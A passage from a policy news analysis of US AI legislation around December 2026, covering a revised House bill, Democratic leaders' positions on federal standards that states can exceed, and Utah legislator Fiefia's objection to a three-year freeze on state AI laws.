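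That makes Obernolte's absence from Trahan's revision somewhat significant. The original bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it does not appear to have moved beyond the two House committees that received it in July. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

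The new House leadership favours federal standards that states can exceed. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, says he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards, and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, won a House seat and has proposed independently verified federal safety standards. Democrats had not settled who would write the law, and some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own authority.

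States can act without waiting. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, and Fiefia will take his seat in the Utah Senate in January. At a panel on 1 December, he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the subject of his own bill. But he objected to freezing state law for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."
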